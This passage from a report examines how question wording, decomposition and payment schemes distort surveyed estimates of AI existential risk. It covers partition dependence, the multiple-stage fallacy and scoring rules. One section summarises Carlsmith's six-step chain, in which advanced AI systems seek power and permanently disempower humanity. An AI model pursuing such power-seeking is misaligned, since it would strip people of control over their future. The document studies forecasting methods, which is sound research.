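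One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said that respondents were choosing the scenario that would best match reality, so "slow" included anything slower. The author said that adding scenarios would have made the survey longer and could have made the answers worse, and that some people had complained that the slow scenario had already arrived. The author agreed that the report should use the words "best matching" when presenting the results, and said that the institute was testing the panel for framing effects.

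This reply explains what "slow" was supposed to mean, but it doesn't show whether the list influenced the answers. The institute could test this by showing a random half of the panel a fourth scenario with little or no progress. If people had been choosing the best match, the new option should take its share almost entirely from "slow". If "moderate" and "rapid" also lost a large share, that would suggest partition dependence.

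The critic later noticed a different problem. The percentages weren't probabilities, because the question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% would choose it if it didn't. The expected share is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20%, or 34%, well above the 20% probability. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, said he had misread the question, so the averages probably mix expected shares with probabilities.

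The institute had asked about the panel's votes so that it could score the forecasts later. It accepted the criticism and corrected the report. An update to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, gives the new wording: the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It would be wrong to quote that figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

### Naming the causes

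People may also give a higher total when a survey asks about the causes of an event one by one. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, offers an explanation. It says that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can bring different amounts of evidence to mind. They compare the support for a description with the support for its alternative:

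P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the strength of the evidence a person thinks of for A. Suppose someone's support is 1 for "AI causes extinction" and 49 for "AI does not cause extinction", so they answer 2%. If a survey instead has separate questions about loss of control, AI-designed weapons and failures of critical infrastructure, naming each danger reminds the person of reasons to take it seriously, so each might have a support of 0.6. Against the same 49, each gets about 1.2%, and the three add up to about 3.6%.

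The options traders in the study by Fox and colleagues showed this pattern when they judged future stock prices. The higher total can be the better one if the list reminds someone of a risk they had forgotten, such as AI-designed weapons. But if they had already allowed for everything on the list, it only inflates their answer.

Naming causes can also lower the total estimate. Some experiments have found this when the examples were weak or unusual, perhaps because people focused on them and neglected more plausible causes. A survey that illustrated AI extinction with a few far-fetched scenarios could therefore get lower estimates than one that gave no examples.

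### Seven kinds of flea

A total can also seem smaller when people read the probabilities of its parts. Karmarkar and Kupor called this the unlikelihood effect and reported it in 13 experiments in 2023. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, describe one in which participants read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some then read that the 58% came from a single species of flea, and others that it came from seven species, at roughly 8% each. Both groups marked the total chance of infection on a slider, and the seven-species group gave lower answers.

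Karmarkar and Kupor suggested that the small numbers made the infection seem unlikely. Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that most people who saw the seven species still answered close to 58%. A small group gave very low answers and brought the average down. In most of the experiments, the two conditions differed mainly among the lowest 10% to 30% of answers.

To find out what that small group was thinking, Ingendahl and colleagues repeated the flea experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. Of those who saw seven species, 61% mentioned the 58% figure, compared with 84% of those who saw one. The effect disappeared among people who mentioned the figure but was large among those who didn't. Some people had averaged the seven probabilities, which gives about 8%, instead of adding them. In further experiments, checking that people remembered the total,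 drawing a diagram or having them practise the arithmetic first reduced the effect and sometimes eliminated it.

These results are consistent with support theory, which concerns people who have to judge the probability of each part. Here, the researchers supplied those probabilities and asked for the total. In an AI survey, the respondents judge the parts, so the software should add them up. The unlikelihood effect matters more when someone publishes the result. If a report divides a 5% risk among five causes at 1% each, some readers may remember the risk as 1%, so the report should show the total beside the parts.

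### A narrower event with a higher probability

Support theory may also explain why the median answer to the AI Impacts question about loss of control was 10%, even though the median for the broader question about AI advances was 5%. But much of this difference may be due to chance. Random assignment makes the groups answering each question similar on average, but not identical. So many researchers answered exactly 5% or 10% that a small difference between the groups could move the median from one to the other.

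Chance is a weaker explanation for the gap between the means, and the same pattern appeared in 2022. AI Impacts reports medians of 5%, 5% and 10% for that year's questions about extremely bad outcomes, and the wording about loss of control again got the 10%. Two surveys with the same result make chance a less likely explanation, although the 2022 survey had a smaller sample and its medians were just as sensitive to round numbers.

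Support theory would explain a real difference, since "inability to control" gives people a reason for the disaster and "future AI advances" doesn't. Psychologists have often found that people judge a combination of two events as more likely than one of those events alone, which is called the conjunction fallacy. Costello and Watts (2017) report in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that at least 80% of judgments show it for some events, and very few do for others. They propose that people judge probabilities correctly apart from random noise. Noise raises estimates of small probabilities on average, so if the more complicated description produces more noise, it can get the higher estimate.

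A survey could settle the matter by asking everyone both questions on separate pages, in random order. Comparing only the first answers would test again whether the wording matters, and comparing each person's two answers would show how many people contradict themselves.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In a chain of steps, unlike a list of causes, every step has to happen, so the probabilities multiply. The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report by a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy, and that make plans based on an accurate understanding of the world. Such systems might seek power over people because power would help them achieve almost any goal.

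| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps happen | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
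| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit every step. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. The total excludes disasters in which people deliberately misuse AI, so it isn't an estimate of all existential risk from AI.

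In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10% but did not publish new numbers for the steps. Raising the first five probabilities by at most 12 points each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, is enough to double the result.

Carlsmith tested this sensitivity and got about 1% with low values for the steps and about 40% with high values. His preferred answer varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he had in mind. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, which could have influenced him in ways he couldn't correct.

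As a check, he made a shorter version with three steps at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because he already knew the first answer and said he had got used to thinking in terms of the six steps.

### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that such chains tend to produce misleadingly low numbers. His example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and given each a 50% chance. When Yudkowsky looked at the forecast, Trump had passed the first four. The remaining two stages, at 50% each, implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

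Yudkowsky identifies three errors people make with such chains. First, they don't fully imagine what they would have learned by a later stage. For example, a candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than expected, so a win in the fifth should seem more likely. Second, they forget that there may be ways around a stage. Third, they prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale, so a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

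Yudkowsky advises avoiding the method altogether, which goes further than his evidence supports. Trump's success doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky chose the example after seeing how the campaign was going. The 74% figure is better evidence that Silver's probabilities for the later stages were too low.

He also criticized an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future doctors revive people frozen after death. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier stages, had looked for alternative routes and found none that mattered, and had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that it is hard to imagine having already been surprised several times, and that his first version had included so many "other" ways to fail that they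 alone had a combined probability of 75%.

Kaufman defends the general method with an example from business. Companies often estimate what share of a website's visitors will buy something by multiplying the proportions who complete each stage, and he says this works much better than guessing the final figure. But a company can measure those proportions, while nobody can measure the probability of each step towards an AI catastrophe. A commenter on Kaufman's Facebook post who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

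Carlsmith accepts in his report that his chain could suffer from these errors, but points out that asking for the final probability directly can hide how many things have to go wrong. Bias in the chain wouldn't make the direct estimate better.

Some of his reviewers thought the chain ran in the wrong direction. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that figure much too low. Soares's own estimate was above 77%, based on three steps with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. He thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a similar concern, that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely, rather than how it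 might avoid one.

Whether the steps lead to catastrophe or to safety matters because people may give similar middling probabilities either way. If each of five steps gets 80%, the probability of catastrophe is 33% when catastrophe needs all five, but 67% when safety does. Carlsmith's report includes a version phrased in terms of things going well, but that version keeps the original steps and subtracts each probability from 100%. It tests whether the phrasing matters and doesn't address the concern that safety might need steps of its own.

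### What compression does to a product

The tendency toward middling probabilities that Yudkowsky describes is a form of compression, so the log-odds line can show how large an error it causes. If the slope is 0.7 and the anchor is 50%, a step with a true probability of 90% has log odds of 2.20, which multiplied by 0.7 gives 1.54, so people estimate the probability at 82%. Similarly, they estimate a true probability of 10% at 18%.

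| True situation | True total | Product of the stated steps | Stated total if asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 90% | 35% | 14% | 39% |
| Three steps at 10% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.79% |

With ten likely steps, the small errors accumulate and the product is less than half the correct value. This is the multiple-stage fallacy as Yudkowsky describes it, and asking directly for the total probability is far more accurate. With three unlikely steps, every step is overestimated and the product is more than five times too high. Asking directly is even less accurate in this case, because the total probability is further from 50% than that of any step.

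Carlsmith's steps lie on both sides of 50%, so their errors largely cancel. If his six numbers were compressed with this slope and anchor, the true ones would be 71%, 88%, 36%, 71%, 36% and 99%, and their product would be 5.6%, almost the same as the original 5.1%. Applying the same correction to the final 5.1% would give 1.5%. Anyone correcting a published estimate therefore needs to know whether its author judged the total or multiplied steps, because the correction for a product belongs on the steps.

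*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that adding up the probabilities of alternative causes can make the total too high, the opposite of what happens with a long chain of likely steps. Suppose the true risk is 1% and comes in equal parts from ten causes that can't occur together. With the same slope and anchor, people asked about the whole risk would say 3.9%. Asked about each cause, they would say 0.79%, which adds up to 7.9%, about double an answer that was already too high. Critics of AI risk can therefore get a small number by listing many steps, while people worried about it can get a large one by listing many causes.

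### Uncertainty about the steps

Carlsmith gave one number for each step, but he wasn't certain of any of them, and other people would choose different ones. An entry in a 2022 essay competition argued that this uncertainty makes a low risk more likely than forecasters realise. Its author asked 42 readers of online forums about rationality and effective altruism to estimate the probability of each step in a similar chain, with no deadline and assuming that someone builds the AI. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7%.

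The author then used a computer to generate 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each step, the computer picked one person's answer at random, so a single forecast could combine the views of six people. It then multiplied the six answers. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. A single low answer makes the product small, and a high answer at another step can't make up for it, because no probability can exceed 100%.

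The headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one multiplies the odds from all 5,000 forecasts, takes the 5,000th root and converts the result back into a probability. The ordinary mean of the same forecasts was 9.6%.

Readers objected that people shouldn't act on the geometric mean. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%, the chance of a catastrophe is the ordinary mean, about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6%. Someone who took bets at 1.6% would lose badly over many such tosses. The author replied that the geometric mean of odds has done well at combining different forecasters' opinions, and that the spread of the results mattered more than any average. Both points are reasonable, but the essay treats the 5,000 results as possible levels of risk, so the ordinary mean is the right one to use.

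Mixing different people's answers across steps also lowers the average. Suppose an optimist gives each of three steps 10% and a pessimist gives each 90%. Their totals are 0.1% and 73%, with a mean of 36.5%. If a computer instead picks one of their two answers at random for each step, the mean falls to 12.5%, because most of the combinations include at least one of the optimist's answers. This mixing assumes that someone who is right about one step is no more likely to be right about the next, which is doubtful when the two people disagree about how AI works in general.

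In the essay's own data, multiplying each person's answers separately gave a mean of 17.3%, nearly twice the 9.6% from mixing answers across people. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. This difference is large for a published average, though the author thought it small compared with the overall uncertainty. Keeping each person's answers together avoids it. The LEAP results suggest that this matters for experts too. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest.

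The essay's observation about the spread of estimates still holds despite these objections. A 10% average could mean that everyone thinks the risk is about 10%, or that most people think it is tiny and a few expect disaster. More research on the step where people disagree most would be far more useful in the second case.

### A procedure for dividing a question

Dividing the question is most useful as a check on a direct answer. The following steps keep the two apart until the end.

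1. Ask for the probability of the whole event and for the probabilities of its parts on separate pages. Randomise which comes first, because people who have just given one answer will try to match it. In a large survey, compare the first answers of the two groups.

2. If the question offers alternatives, include one for "none of these" and give random groups lists of different lengths. A large change in the probability of an option that appears on every list is a sign of partition dependence. If it asks about causes, say how to count a disaster with two causes, so that nobody counts it twice.

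3. Make each step conditional on the earlier ones, and describe the situation in full. For Carlsmith's fifth step, the question could begin: "Suppose AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power." Ask what the respondent would have learned from this before asking for a number.

4. Ask how the event could happen without passing through every step, and get a probability for all such routes together. Add this to the product. Then have the respondent draw up a separate chain that ends in safety, and check whether the two totals come to about 100%.

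5. Let the software do the arithmetic, one person at a time. Take the median or mean of the finished totals, since multiplying the median answers to each step describes a forecaster who may not exist.

6. Show each person both results and ask them to explain the gap. They should be free to change either one. Publish the original answers along with the revised ones.

Suppose someone gives 10% for the whole event and then 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% for the four steps of one route to it. The product is 3.6%, and another 1% for other routes brings the total to 4.6%. When asked about the gap, they may realise that they had not imagined how bad things would already be by the last step, and raise its probability from 30% to 60%. The total is then 8.2%, close to the direct answer. Or they may decide that the 10% was only a number they had heard elsewhere, and lower it. If they can't choose, they should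 report a range from 4.6% to 10%.

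## Rewarding honest answers with scoring rules

Someone who has worked through every part of a divided question can still enter a careless number, or one chosen to make an impression. Researchers try to prevent this by paying for accuracy. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a payment. The rule is proper if people earn the most on average by stating the probability they believe.

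Paying people under a scoring rule can also distort their answers. Each possible answer is a different gamble on the event, so giving an answer means choosing between gambles. Probability weighting, which otherwise affects only choices, can then change the stated probability.

### Why honesty pays

The most common scoring rule is the quadratic rule. Forecasters also know it as the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who published a version in 1950. If someone states a probability r, the score is 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is p therefore expects an average score of

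p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The answer r appears only in the last term, which is smallest when r = p. An honest answer therefore earns the highest reward on average, and any other answer reduces that average by the square of its distance from the belief.

The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln(r) if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. The average score someone expects is

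p × ln(r) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − r)

The average changes with r at a rate of p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r). This rate is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so the average is again highest at r = p.

### What it costs to misstate a tiny probability

Both rules give honest answers the highest expected score, but the advantage over dishonest answers is very small when the probability is tiny. The table shows how much a dishonest answer costs on average if each point of score is worth $100.

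| Belief | Answer | Cost, quadratic rule | Cost, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | $4.00 | $8.23 |
| 0.001% | 1% | 1 cent | $1.00 |
| 1% | 0.001% | 1 cent | $5.91 |
| 1 in 30 million | 2% | 4 cents | $2.02 |
| 1 in 30 million | 0.001% | a millionth of a cent | a tenth of a cent |

Someone who believes 0.001% but states 1%, a thousand times too high, loses on average about 0.0001 points under the quadratic rule and 0.01 under the logarithmic one. At $100 per point, that is a cent or a dollar. The organisers would have to offer about $100,000 per point to make the same mistake cost $10 under the quadratic rule. Few people would spend long deciding between 1% and 0.001% to earn an extra cent, so a paid answer of 1% may be as careless as an unpaid one.

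The logarithmic rule does better because it penalises a low answer heavily if the event happens. A participant who had stated 0.001% would then lose 11.5 points, or about $1,150, and one who had stated 0% would lose an infinite amount. Experimenters can't collect such sums from participants, which is one reason they usually choose the quadratic rule, whose scores always lie between 0 and 1. Even the logarithmic rule offers almost no reward for distinguishing 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 30 million.

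### How probability weighting gets into a paid answer

Suppose someone values money in proportion to its amount but weights probabilities as prospect theory describes. If this person's answer is below 50%, the quadratic rule pays more when the event doesn't happen. For gains, the theory applies the weighting function w to the chance of the better result and gives the remaining weight to the worse one. The better result has a probability of 1 − p, so its weight is w(1 − p), and the worse result gets 1 − w(1 − p). The average score is the same as before except that this last weight has replaced p, so the best answer is

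r = 1 − w(1 − p)

The payments are gains, so the relevant estimate from the 1992 experiment is γ = 0.61. For a belief of 1%, w(99%) is about 0.912, which makes the best answer 8.8%. For a belief of 0.1%, the best answer is 2.3%. The person reports a higher probability than they believe because they underweight the near-certain payment, so they give up a little of it in exchange for a larger payment if the unlikely event happens. If a fixed bonus keeps every payment positive, switching to the logarithmic rule wouldn't help, because the same substitution gives the same answer.

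Risk aversion pushes answers in the same direction. People who value each extra dollar less than the last will also accept a lower average payment to make the two possible payments more equal. Someone who values money at its square root and doesn't weight probabilities should report a 1% belief as 3.6%.

In *Lossed in translation*, Offerman and Palley (2015) propose loss aversion as another cause. In their model, people expect a certain payment and feel anything less as a loss, even if they still come away with money. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, and we leave out the model's other features, people act as though the odds of the lower-paying result were 2.25 times as high. Someone who believes the probability is 1% then answers 2.2%. Anyone whose belief is between about 31% and 69% answers exactly 50%, because that answer pays the same whatever happens and so can't result in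 a loss. This is another reason to be wary of answers of 50%, which may come from people who have an opinion but don't want to bet on it.

| Belief | Answer with probability weighting (γ = 0.61) | Answer with risk aversion (square root) | Answer with loss aversion (2.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 440,000 |

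So an answer of a little over 2% could come from a loss-averse person who believes 1%, or from someone who weights probabilities and believes 0.1%. An analyst who sees only the answer can't tell which, and choosing the wrong formula would make their estimate of the person's belief off by a factor of ten.

None of these effects could reconcile the college graduates' two answers. Even if the quadratic rule had determined their pay, probability weighting would have led them to answer 2% only if they believed the probability was about 1 in 1,300.

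### Measuring each person's distortion

An analyst can remove a distortion without knowing its cause. *A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) proposed measuring the distortion directly. Participants were paid for the probabilities they gave to statements they couldn't be sure of, such as whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861, and to events with known chances, such as two ten-sided dice showing a number from 01 to 25. The answers about known chances show how each person distorts a probability. If someone answers 30% when the dice give a 25% chance, and also answers 30% for the snow, the researchers infer that the person's belief about the snow is 25%.

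The method corrects for probability weighting, risk aversion and loss aversion together, without a formula for w. It assumes that people distort their beliefs about snow the same way they distort the chances of dice rolls. It also fails wherever people give the same answer to several different chances. The 93 participants answered 50% in 15.3% of cases, although 50% was the right answer in only 5%. An answer of 50% could therefore have come from many different beliefs, and the correction can't recover which one.

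An earlier version of the method shows why the same problem would be serious for extinction. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, asked 21 people to judge from 20 tosses whether a coin was fair or tended to repeat its last result. The participants then chose between gambles with the same payments as the scoring rule and known chances from 10% to 90%. One participant treated a 90% chance as certain and a 10% chance as zero. The researchers converted this person's answers of 100% to 95%, the middle of the range they could represent. By the same rule, the answer of someone who considered extinction impossible would change from 0% to 5%, which is the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey.

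Finer measurements could avoid this, but they would be hard to make. The lowest known chance in the 2009 experiment was 5%, and two ten-sided dice can't produce a chance below 1%. Six ten-sided dice could produce a chance of one in a million, but with $100 at stake, someone who answered 0.1% for that event would lose only a hundredth of a cent on average. The answers would therefore mostly reflect how much care people took.

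The correction also made little difference in the coin experiment. After leaving out three people whose choices were inconsistent, Sonnemans and Offerman found that the average answer was 60.8% before the correction and 60.3% after it. The correction moved the typical participant's answers by only a few percentage points. The experiment had too few people to rule out a moderate distortion, but it is a reason not to assume a large one.

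Correcting answers with a formula can make them less accurate. In the undergraduate thesis *Finding True Beliefs*, Thammaiah (2011) estimated how online workers valued money and weighted probabilities, then used the results to infer their beliefs from their paid answers. The original answers were close to the correct probabilities, and the correction made them significantly less accurate. Perhaps the payments were too small for the workers to treat them as gambles. If so, the workers' lottery choices showed a distortion that wasn't present in their forecasts.

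Offerman and Palley recommend changing the payments instead. Their version of the quadratic rule shrinks any shortfall below the payment for a safe answer of 50%, to offset the extra weight people put on losses. Participants just see a different table of payments. In an experiment, this brought their answers close to the true probabilities, and adjusting the table to each person's loss aversion worked no better than using one table for everyone.

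### Paying in chances of a prize

The binarized scoring rule is meant to remove the distortion for everyone without measuring it. The score determines a person's chance of winning a fixed prize, rather than the amount of money they receive. If the prize is $8, someone who states a probability r has a chance of 1 − (1 − r)² of winning it if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't.

The only possible payments are $8 and nothing, so it no longer matters how much less a second dollar is worth than the first. Probability weighting should not matter either if people combine the two stages into one overall chance of winning. They may overweight or underweight that chance, but they always give a higher chance a higher weight, so their best answer is still the one that maximises the overall chance. The calculation for the quadratic rule shows that this is the honest answer.

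Some early evidence was favourable. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) found in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* that people paid this way answered as if they valued money in proportion to its amount. But the argument holds only if people combine the two chances correctly, or trust someone who has done it for them.

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people answer honestly under a scoring rule. They told students the chance that a computer would pick a red urn over a blue one, then asked them to report it, so the right answer was on the screen. Each student did this ten times, with chances of 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. The researchers told every student that the most accurate answer gave the best chance of winning $8, but gave groups of about 60 students different amounts of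 further information.

| What students knew about the payment | Wrong answers overall | Wrong when the chance was 50% | Wrong at other chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| Also how random draws decide the prize, in words | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Exact chances of winning for every answer | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Exact chances, with a calculator to combine them | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |

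Seeing the exact incentives nearly doubled the share of wrong answers. When students in that group were wrong, they missed by 17 percentage points on average and tended to err towards 50%. Confusion about the task doesn't fully explain these errors, because students who knew less about the payment did better. In another group, students learned the incentives gradually from feedback after each round, and their share of wrong answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

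The temptation is easy to see with a small probability. Someone who believes 1% but answers 11% raises the chance of winning if the event happens from 2% to 21%. If it doesn't happen, the chance falls only from 99.99% to 98.79%. The higher answer looks better, but it lowers the overall chance of winning by 1 percentage point. In a separate test, Danz and colleagues gave 162 people the same pairs of chances without asking for any probability, and most still failed to pick the pair with the highest overall chance.

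The pull towards 50% was stronger for chances further from 50%. Danz and colleagues treated each answer as a mixture of the true chance and 50%. They estimated that the 50% had a weight of 29% when the true chance was 20% or 80%, and 15% when it was 30% or 70%. With a weight of 29%, a true chance of 1% would give an average answer of about 15%. The experiment included no chance below 20%, so this calculation shouldn't be used to correct real answers, but it shows how much the method of eliciting answers could matter for rare events.

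The distortion also affected beliefs that people had to form for themselves. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study in which men were more confident than women of winning an arithmetic contest. When participants didn't see the exact incentives, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance did. When they did see the incentives, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance. A payment scheme can therefore hide a real disagreement between groups, which would be a serious problem in a study comparing AI experts with superforecasters.

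*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared paid and unpaid ways of asking for a probability. Online participants received information that determined the right probability. One group stated it with no payment for accuracy, and another answered under the binarized rule. For the third group, a computer drew a random chance of winning. If that chance was higher than the participant's stated probability, the participant played a lottery with that chance. Otherwise, the participant won if the event happened.

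Both paid methods took more time and effort than stating a probability, and neither clearly improved accuracy. The binarized rule produced systematically larger errors. Participants who were good with probabilities made smaller errors under the random-draw method but not under the binarized rule, so recruiting numerate forecasters wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. But superforecasters have far more practice with scoring rules than the typical online participant, and might avoid hedging.

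Nobody has yet properly tested the binarized rule on very rare events. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a study that asked people about outcomes of the UK National Lottery, where the true chances are known. The chance of winning the jackpot, by matching six numbers out of 59, is about 1 in 45 million, so the lottery could supply questions with probabilities as extreme as any estimate people give for extinction. But Lehmann recruited only 8 of the planned 140 participants, too few to support a conclusion.

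For now, researchers who use the binarized rule should tell participants that honesty gives the best chance of winning, describe the random draws in words, and leave out the table of chances. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this, because incentives that work best when hidden aren't motivating people as intended. They suggest offering stronger incentives for simpler questions, such as whether a probability is above or below a threshold.

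For rare events, that could be a large improvement. Suppose a researcher offers a choice between $10,000 if an event happens and a lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of $10,000. Someone who believes the event has a one in a million chance loses about $10 on average by betting on the event. Under a quadratic rule with $10,000 at stake, the same person would lose only a cent on average by answering 1 in 1,000. Probability weighting also cancels out, as in Wakker's method of matching bets.

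However, the rest of the questionnaire can still affect people's answers when they are paid. Zihlmann (2026) reports in *Compressed Beliefs* that the way researchers ask a question creates an uninformative default, which changes stated beliefs even when the incentives are sound. The effect appeared in laboratory tasks, sports betting and inflation forecasts. Anyone who pays for estimates of AI risk still needs to vary the format and the reference risks.

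### Nobody can collect after extinction

All of these methods need an outcome that someone can check and a participant who can spend the winnings. If humanity goes extinct, there will be neither. A payment under the quadratic rule then has value only if humanity survives, so the average that matters to a forecaster is

(1 − p) × (1 − r²)

This is highest at r = 0, whatever the forecaster believes. A rule that is proper for elections and hurricanes therefore rewards everyone for saying extinction is impossible, even people who consider it likely. The logarithmic rule has the same defect. The problem is milder for a catastrophe short of extinction, because most people could survive it, though prize money might not be worth much to them.

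Even without extinction, the long wait weakens the incentive. A tournament held in 2022 would have to pay its prizes in 2100, when most of the participants will be dead. At 5% interest, $100 paid after 78 years is worth about $2.20 today, so the one-cent reward for stating 0.001% instead of 1% would be worth about a fiftieth of a cent.

A lender could pay a worried forecaster now and ask for repayment only if humanity survives. Someone who expects extinction should accept a larger repayment than someone who doesn't. But the repayment also depends on interest rates and on how badly the forecaster needs the money. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% should accept a repayment only about 0.1% larger, which would be impossible to distinguish from the effect of a slightly different interest rate. Such a loan could therefore distinguish a forecaster who puts the risk at 50% from one who puts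 it at 1%, but it couldn't distinguish 1% from one in a million.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the unobservable outcome with one the organisers can observe within days. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed it for questions like these in the same year as the XPT. The organisers randomly assign forecasters with excellent records to separate teams. Each team predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer it gets.

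The method relies on each team expecting the other to be careful and honest. If you know that skilled people are studying the same question with the same evidence, your best guess at their answer is the one you would reach by studying the question carefully yourself. Each forecaster then has a reason to work out the true probability, even though nobody will ever check it.

But other lines of reasoning are also consistent. If everyone expects everyone else to say 1%, saying 1% earns the most, and the same is true of 0.01% or 20%. Karger and colleagues recognise this and say that the tournament's rules have to make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive, so that the truth is the easiest answer for teams to coordinate on.

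The XPT used reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary accuracy scores. Participants saw another team's forecasts and reasoning before giving their final answers. They could learn from arguments they might have missed, but they could also see what number other people were likely to give, which made it easier than in the original proposal to predict others' answers without studying the question.

The main evidence for the method comes from its supporters. Karger and colleagues cite their own 2021 work, in which forecasters' scores for predicting other forecasters were highly correlated with their accuracy about real events, at least in the short run. That work doesn't test the method on tiny probabilities or on events 80 years away. Karger and colleagues advise treating such scores warily, as imperfect substitutes that should be trusted only if they reduce noise and bias or predict measurable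 outcomes.

Critics can object that reciprocal scoring rewards agreement. A forecaster who believes the risk from AI is 5% but expects the other team's median to be 0.4% would expect to earn the most by answering 0.4%, even if she has found an argument that the others have missed. The, strength of this incentive depends on the scale. If the penalty is the squared difference between the two percentages, answering 5% costs her only about 21 cents with $100 at stake, so she could easily afford to be honest. If the organisers measure the difference in log odds, the two answers are far apart and the penalty is much larger. Using log odds would motivate people to distinguish tiny probabilities, but it would also put more pressure on them to conform.

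At the end of the XPT, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of AI extinction still differed by a factor of about eight. The gap should have closed if the rewards had pushed everyone towards a common number, so its persistence is some evidence that they did not. The gap is weaker evidence against conformity within each group, where forecasters could learn what similar people thought and move towards it.

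Reciprocal scoring can't reveal a bias that both teams share, and it penalises the first person to correct it. Suppose all the forecasters compress their probabilities, so that they report a belief of one in a million as 0.1%. Someone who notices this and reports one in a million will score worse than someone who repeats the error, because the other team's median is still 0.1%.

Karger and colleagues suggest asking each forecaster for their own estimate and a prediction of the other team's estimate. The organisers should publish the two answers separately. If they pay only for the prediction, forecasters can state an unusual belief without losing money. A large difference between the two answers would show that a forecaster knowingly disagrees with the group, which a single number would not show.

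Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters based on what other people say, so their payment no longer depends on whether extinction happens. This prevents their weighting of extinction's probability from distorting the answer they are paid for. The formula 1 − w(1 − p) therefore doesn't describe the best answer, and reversing it would not recover a forecaster's belief. Weighting could still affect how a forecaster bets on the other team's median, but the probabilities in that bet are moderate, such as a 30% chance that the median is above 1%.

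Prizes can create a different distortion on questions that organisers score in the usual way. If only the top scorer wins a prize, forecasters try to maximise their chance of finishing first instead of their average score. Suppose 100 people all believe that an event has a 1% chance. If one of them states 0% and the rest state 1%, that person wins whenever the event doesn't happen, which they all expect 99% of the time. Such a prize pushes small stated probabilities down, while probability weighting pushes them up, so an analyst needs to know the prize rules before deciding which way to correct. Paying everyone according to their score avoids this distortion.

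### Surveys that don't pay for accuracy

AI Impacts offered its respondents $50 whatever they answered. Their answers weren't gambles, so the survey contains no payment distortion to remove.

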